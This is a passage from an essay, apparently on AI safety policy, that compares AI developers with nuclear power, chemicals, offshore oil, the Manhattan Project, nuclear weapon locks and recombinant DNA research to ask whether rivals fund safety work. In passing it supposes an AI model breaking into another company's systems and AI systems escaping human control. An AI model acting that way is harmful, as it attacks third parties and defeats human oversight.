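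Membership of INPO is voluntary in theory, but utilities are under pressure to do well in its inspections. The inspectors are experienced plant operators, so they are hard to mislead. Oil & Gas Journal, covering the Deepwater Horizon commission, reported that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, for five or six weeks at a time. Utilities' chief executives learn how one another's plants scored, which embarrasses those at the bottom. INPO also gives its ratings to the industry's insurer, and Devanney believes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO is backed by a government regulator that can shut a plant down.

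Reactor performance improved a great deal. INPO's president, James Ellis, says in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible power in the 1980s and 91% by about 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none. The economists Wolak and Taylor partly credit INPO's monitoring and incentives for the industry's relative success in managing risk. Government regulation also became stricter after the accident, so the improvement was not due to INPO alone.

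A reactor that runs at 91% instead of 63% sells 44% more electricity, so much of this safety effort paid for itself. The utilities also had little reason to undermine one another, because most of them had a local monopoly when INPO began. How their plants compared with others affected their reputation and insurance, but a well-run plant in Ohio could not take customers from a badly run one in Florida. INPO is therefore good evidence that a shared danger can make companies help the weakest among them, but much poorer evidence that close rivals would do so.

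INPO's work is mainly safety effort, such as setting standards for running plants, reviewing training and spreading the lessons of past accidents. Utilities fund research separately through the Electric Power Research Institute, which they founded in the early 1970s, when Congress was considering a tax on electricity to pay for a government research agency. They were already sharing the cost of research before the Three Mile Island accident, and the threat of a tax motivated them more than fear of a meltdown.

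An AI version of INPO would also be about safety effort, but it could do more than the White House Accord to help developers trust one another. INPO's members can see how they compare with one another, though the public can't. Under the Accord, each company's auditor reports only on that company.

### Voluntary promises in the chemical industry

In December 1984, a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared damage to their reputation and new laws. In the late 1980s, their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to promise to follow. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections, and the association did not expel companies that broke the promise.

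Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the government each year, weighted by toxicity. For both members and non-members, they compared each company's emissions with the level predicted by its size and type of production, from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

The companies that joined the programme tended to be large, well known and more polluting than others in the same line of business. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because some companies join for the reputation and then do little.

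Members and non-members differed from the start, so the programme may not have caused all of the slower improvement. Routine pollution is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. In two 2013 studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that belonging to Responsible Care increased a plant's pollution but reduced its accidents. This may be because an explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry, while a gradual release attracts little attention.

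If the same holds for AI, voluntary promises should work best against failures that everyone notices, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice that a developer had stopped funding alignment research for superhuman systems. The companies with the most to gain from signing such promises may also be those with the worst records, so a signature is weak evidence of a company's safety unless somebody checks what the company does afterwards.

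### Research that oil companies did not do

On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which was working in water about a mile deep. The explosion killed 11 men, and oil flowed into the sea for nearly three months. Research on containment (sealing a damaged well or capturing its oil at the source) and clean-up (removing oil that has already spread) would have helped.

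Of the cases here, this one is most like alignment research, because the companies needed the knowledge before the disaster, any of them could have used it, and none could earn much by selling it.

Staff of the Deepwater Horizon commission asked five large oil companies what they had spent on clean-up research since 1990. The answers appear in the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Response/Clean-Up Technology Research & Development and the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, a draft paper that also gives three of the companies' total research budgets:

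| Company | Spending on clean-up research | All research, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | About $60 million over 20 years, including containment | $1.05 billion |
| Shell | About $5 million a year, including payments to outside bodies | Not given |
| ConocoPhillips | No separate figure, but took part in a $1.2 million joint project | $190 million |
| Chevron | Generally did no research of its own | $603 million |
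| BP | No separate figure | Not given |

ExxonMobil's average of $3 million a year was about 0.3% of its 2009 research budget. The staff concluded that spending within the companies was "minimal at best".

The companies had also briefly paid for joint research. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, they founded the Marine Spill Response Corporation, which began with a five-year research programme worth $30 million to $35 million. After the five years, the corporation closed the programme on the grounds that the programme had met its objectives, and by 2010 it had no research budget. Its members still gave it $70 million to $75 million in a typical year, most of which went on running costs. Between 1990 and 2008, the value of its ships and equipment fell from about $325 million to $113 million.

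The five largest oil companies provided about 80% of its budget, as Olson's theory would predict, but the budget was still too small. Some big companies also stayed out of other joint efforts. BP and Shell did not join Clean Gulf Associates until September 2010, though the group had kept clean-up equipment in the Gulf since 1972.

Containment was in no better state. *Stopping the Spill*, a paper by the commission's staff, calls the effort to control the well unprecedented. In a passage quoted by beSpacific, it describes both the industry and the government as unprepared for a deepwater blowout, but credits BP with designing, building and using new containment equipment within months. One oil executive thought that clean-up technology had advanced by a decade in four months. The companies could therefore have acquired this knowledge earlier.

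Free riding may help explain why no company had paid for such equipment alone. On 21 July 2010, when the well was capped but not yet permanently sealed, ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell and ConocoPhillips announced that they would share the cost. They promised an initial $1 billion to a new non-profit joint venture, the Marine Well Containment Company. That was about 17 times what ExxonMobil had reported spending on spill research in 20 years. The spill had changed the companies' incentives as well as their beliefs. The government had stopped new deepwater drilling by every company, and later required each one to show that it could contain a blowout before drilling again.

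Competitive pressure is not a convincing explanation for the earlier neglect. Any of these companies could have spent a few million dollars a year without losing its place in the industry. Spending also did not clearly follow rank. BP had overtaken Shell as the leading company in the Gulf but could not identify any spending. ExxonMobil, which had been responsible for the Alaskan spill, reported the largest total, so its experience may have mattered more than its size.

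Research funding rose after the 1989 spill and fell after the mid-1990s, when memories of it had begun to fade. In a passage quoted by Network Rail, the commission explains that spending on safety and containment did not keep up with the move into deep water because profits were high and no major crisis had occurred. Oil companies could have used those profits to fund this research, but they did not. If AI developers behave the same way, the alignment and security work that began after the incidents of summer 2026 could shrink after a few years without a major incident.

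### Whether oil could copy nuclear power

The commission considered an industry safety body like INPO for offshore oil. Co-chairman William Reilly wanted strong government regulation to back it, and told Reuters that the body might share its evaluations of drilling projects with insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' existing trade association, was a poor candidate because it both wrote the industry's safety standards and lobbied on its behalf. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet. The government then adopted many of those standards as regulations. A body that needs the agreement of its least careful member is unlikely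 to set demanding standards. The joint standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could have the same problem, especially if it also lobbies for them in Washington.

A safety body like INPO is harder to run in oil than in nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that only 26 utilities owned America's reactors, while oil has many more companies, a wider range of technology and more secrets to protect. Oil & Gas Journal adds that joint action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns that regulated utilities mostly avoid. Frontier AI has few companies, as nuclear power does, but it shares oil's secrecy and antitrust problems, and its companies compete much more directly than the utilities did.

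### Where the comparisons break down

Airlines have had many accidents to learn from. Rose's sample contains roughly 980, but her main estimate was only borderline statistically significant. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems escaping human control, so developers can't adjust their spending in response to changes in the rate of such incidents.

Companies can also draw the wrong lesson from frequent small accidents. They reported 79 losses of well control in the American part of the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, yet the industry did not prepare for a large one in deep water. BP announced that it had cut injuries and spills by about 75% in the decade to 2009, but those figures did not measure the risk of explosions. Inquiries into earlier disasters at its refineries had found that it paid attention to slips and sprains while neglecting the hazards that cause explosions. AI developers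 could make the same mistake by treating better scores on today's alignment tests as evidence about much stronger systems.

The organizations in these cases also survived, at least long enough to change. Exxon paid more than $3 billion for its Alaskan spill and then rebuilt its safety management. The US Navy lost the nuclear submarine Thresher and 129 people in 1963, created a new safety system within 54 days, and has not lost a submarine certified under that system since. INPO, Responsible Care and the Marine Well Containment Company were also created after disasters. Industries that reform only after their worst accident are no guide to a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond. They may be a fair guide to smaller AI accidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their security after the incidents of 2026.

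Established regulators are another difference, and they may matter more than anything about the companies. From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, with the same rank, wealth and mission, so *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the gap to different regulations and safety cultures. Working conditions and the mix of contractors could explain part of the gap.

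A regulator can also fail. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the 737 MAX's certification. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the MCAS flight-control software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed about three months later. But the agency had the power to ground every 737 MAX, and it then did so. No American agency yet certifies frontier models the way the FAA certifies aircraft.

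Finally, none of these industries offered a single prize for being first. When American Airlines placed its order in July 2011, it bought 260 aircraft from Airbus and committed to 200 from Boeing, half of them the existing model. Boeing cut corners even though being late would have cost it market share, not the whole market. A developer that expected the first superhuman system to decide who wins would have a stronger reason to hurry, so the record of these industries may understate how much competition reduces safety effort and restraint. But oil companies faced no such race, could easily afford safety research and still did very little of it, so removing the prize would probably not be enough to get alignment research funded.

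## Safety research in the nuclear arms race and in early genetic engineering

The people on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, believed they were in a race for a single decisive prize, and for a time they believed they were losing. If that kind of pressure stops people from studying a possible catastrophe, it should have stopped them.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

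In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan that summer to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton.

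Another physicist, Hans Bethe, meanwhile worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". Bethe recalled in an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that his work quickly convinced both Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later had Emil Konopinski, a colleague at Los Alamos, do a more thorough calculation.

A fire in the air can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a report dated August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test. Where they were unsure, they assumed the worst, such as that every reaction released the maximum possible energy. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor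 of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke write that a bomb heats the air to a few million degrees, which is tens of thousands of times cooler.

The report's summary concludes that no self-spreading reaction "is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The report ends by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

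People still disagree about whether physicists had settled, before Trinity, that the bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Bethe insisted that they had settled it completely. Wiescher and Langanke reply that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so nobody could rule ignition out, and that the worry lasted throughout the weapons tests. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton said he had approved the test only after calculating the odds of ignition at slightly under three in a million. Bethe thought she had misunderstood him. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place.

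If Compton did accept odds of three in a million, the expected death toll was about 7,000 in a world of 2.3 billion people. About 94% of the world's population lived outside the United States and had no say in the decision.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to make the measurements and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. The programme also measured reactions between the fuels for Teller's planned hydrogen bomb. As with much alignment research, the same equipment and skills served both safety and capability.

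### The German lead

*When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) traces how the belief in a German lead faded. The August 1943 entry comes from Makhijani.

| Date | What Allied officials believed |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due |
| August 1943 | An American committee thought Germany might still get a bomb first if the war dragged on |
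| End of 1943 | British intelligence concluded that the German programme was going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not rule it out |
| June 1944 | The secretary of war told congressmen about the race in the past tense |
| November 1944 | The scientist leading the search for German research in Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon |

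Compton had no intelligence about German progress when he wrote that warning, and it helped his case for a faster American programme. He wrote it in the same summer that Oppenheimer came to see him, so the project's fear of being behind was at its height when its physicists learned that their bomb might burn the atmosphere. They did the safety research anyway, but kept working on the bomb at the same time.

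The research needed only a few physicists and delayed nothing, and a mistake would have killed them too. The case therefore shows that a developer that thinks it is behind will still fund cheap research into a disaster it would share. It is weak evidence about research that costs a fifth of the budget. Emery and colleagues blame uncertainty about Germany for the choice of development over safety, and write that Teller privately urged a delay. The claim about Teller conflicts with Bethe's recollection that Teller was quickly convinced, and if Bethe's calculation was right, a delay would have added very little safety.

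Germany, which was actually behind in the race, did less safety research. When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction could continue without limit, he did not get a clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. But Nautilus attributes the weak German effort to doubts that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war. The Federation of American Scientists gives a more flattering explanation, that German physicists quietly played down the bomb to keep it from Hitler. Wellerstein's account is closer to the one in Nautilus. He says the Germans judged the project too large and too risky to take on.

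The United States kept working on the atomic bomb after its rival, Germany, surrendered in May 1945, and carried out the Trinity test that July. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in December 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that his colleagues gave several reasons for staying, including curiosity about whether the bomb would work, the hope of ending the war with Japan, and fear for their careers. He thought most of them had no moral qualms. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, cautions that Rotblat's departure was more complicated than the usual story that he left for reasons of conscience.

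Rotblat also recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The leader in a race can outlast one rival and then find another, or find another use for what it is building. An AI developer that promises to slow down once it is safely ahead might find a similar reason to keep going.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. Designers put it deep inside the weapon to make it hard to bypass (Bellovin, 2004). Early locks used short codes. Someone who could try a four-digit code every ten seconds would try every combination in about 28 hours. Later versions used longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses. With a six-digit code and ten guesses, a thief would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding the code.

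The United States developed the locks mainly to secure weapons stationed with its allies. By 1960 it had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces across Europe, and visitors from Congress and Los Alamos were alarmed to find allied aircraft carrying American bombs guarded by little more than a sentry. A later official review, described in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, found the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended more protection against the seizure of weapons assigned to other countries' forces. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American troops (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962).

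The United States, which paid for the locks, was ahead in the arms race. It had roughly 25,000 warheads at the time and the Soviet Union had about 3,000, so it could easily afford the locks and tolerate any small loss of readiness. But it wanted them because it had put weapons where other people could take them, not because it was ahead. A country that kept its warheads at home had less need for locks. Kennedy's order also covered weapons not yet sent to Europe, so the locks may have made it easier to keep sending them.

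The United States led the arms race and had invented the locks, but parts of its military resisted using them, fearing that a lock might fail or slow them down in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force set the separate launch codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which would have made the codes useless. The Air Force has denied this. The Navy's submarines did not need comparable codes from outside the vessel to launch their missiles until the 1990s.

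### Giving the locks to a rival

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit the United States, so American officials had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. If locks cut the yearly chance of such a launch from 0.2% to 0.1%, and a launch would have cost the United States $1 trillion, the locks were worth $1 billion a year to the Americans, who could tell the Soviets about them at almost no cost.

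In December 1962, the Pentagon's top lawyer, John McNaughton, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, apparently hoping that Moscow would notice. Some accounts say that American officials offered technical help in about 1971, the year the two countries signed an agreement to guard against accidental and unauthorised use. The Soviet Union did develop its own locks, but it had strong reasons of its own to keep control of its weapons, and it isn't clear how much the American hints contributed. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls this cooperation, which overstates the American role if the Americans mostly passed on the idea and left the engineering to the Soviets.

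American governments were more reluctant to share designs. In the 1970s, they helped France indirectly. French scientists described their work, and Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for help with locks, reportedly because the details would have revealed too much about American warheads. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but decided against giving it the locks. Pakistani officials worried that American hardware might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

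The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains the pattern partly by how complicated the technology is. A rival can copy a simple lock from a description, but copying a sophisticated one takes practical knowledge that engineers pass on only through long contact and some trust. RAND draws a similar lesson for AI, that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But it warns that making Chinese AI safer could make it more capable, and suggests that the United States might do better to share risk-management procedures and incident reports than technical methods.

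That advice would leave out much of alignment research. A leader can safely tell a rival that a test exists or that a certain kind of training has failed. It has much less reason to share a training method that also makes models more useful, even though sharing it might do more to prevent a catastrophe. Pakistan's suspicion is a reason to openly publish methods that rivals can check, instead of supplying finished tools.

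### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Early genetic engineers stood to gain scientific recognition, and later money. They made recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971, Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed that step after another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. By 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had shown a simple way to copy foreign DNA in bacteria, so many laboratories could soon do similar experiments.

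In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins
- inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer or infect animals

During the moratorium, researchers were asked only to think carefully before adding other animal DNA to bacteria, so most of the field could keep working. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. They kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments.

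Several of the scientists who signed the letter were giving up experiments they were among the best placed to do. Rivalry made this restraint harder, because a laboratory that ignored the letter could have published first. But the leaders would not lose ground if everyone paused, and a laboratory that broke the pause would have had trouble getting credit for an experiment that colleagues had publicly agreed not to do. Berg later wrote that, as far as anyone knew, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium.

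Asilomar also led to technical work much closer to alignment research. Participants wanted a strain of *E. coli* that every group could use and that was too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama expected to make one in weeks but took more than a year. The strain was safer but awkward to work with, a drawback comparable to an alignment tax. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the field, later paid for tests of whether bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus could infect mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, which helped to justify looser rules. Public money paid for most of this shared research, and no laboratory had to fall behind its competitors to do it.

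### From a promise to rules

In June 1976, NIH issued binding guidelines for the research it funded. They set four levels of laboratory security, and a university that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. Companies that took no NIH money were free to ignore them, although many said they would comply. Some cities added their own rules. Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied it.

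The rules came under more strain once researchers were competing to develop a product. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing Harvard to copy the rat insulin gene. The team used a carrier for the DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with a certified carrier, and they still published first. The incident led to a Senate hearing after it became public.

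Researchers next competed to produce human insulin. The guidelines forced the Harvard team to take its experiment to a high-security military laboratory in England in 1978. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded two years earlier, and its academic partners built the gene from chemicals instead. The guidelines restricted synthetic DNA much less, and Genentech's team produced insulin first. The rules had helped the competitor that avoided their most expensive requirements, although its method was probably no more dangerous.

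Berg thought Asilomar had been possible because the commercial stakes were small. In 2008 he wrote that most researchers in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, which was no longer true once many had ties to companies. The timing mostly supports him, but there were already some commercial stakes. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and eventually earned more than $200 million from it with the University of California. Scientists also competed fiercely. The moratorium may have held mainly because researchers gave up little by complying. It covered only a few experiments, a meeting was planned to review it, and the agency that funded the work supported it.

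Historians and participants disagree about whether the moratorium and the Asilomar conference were worthwhile. Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility. The historian Susan Wright argues that the scientists defined the problem narrowly as laboratory accidents, which let them keep control of it and left out biological weapons. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to think the moratorium had been a mistake because the feared dangers did not appear. The organisers could not have known that in 1974, and seven months was a modest delay in exchange for time to find out. An AI developer that paused for seven months in 2026 would give up far more, and there is no agency that funds most of the industry's research and could therefore make its rivals pause too.
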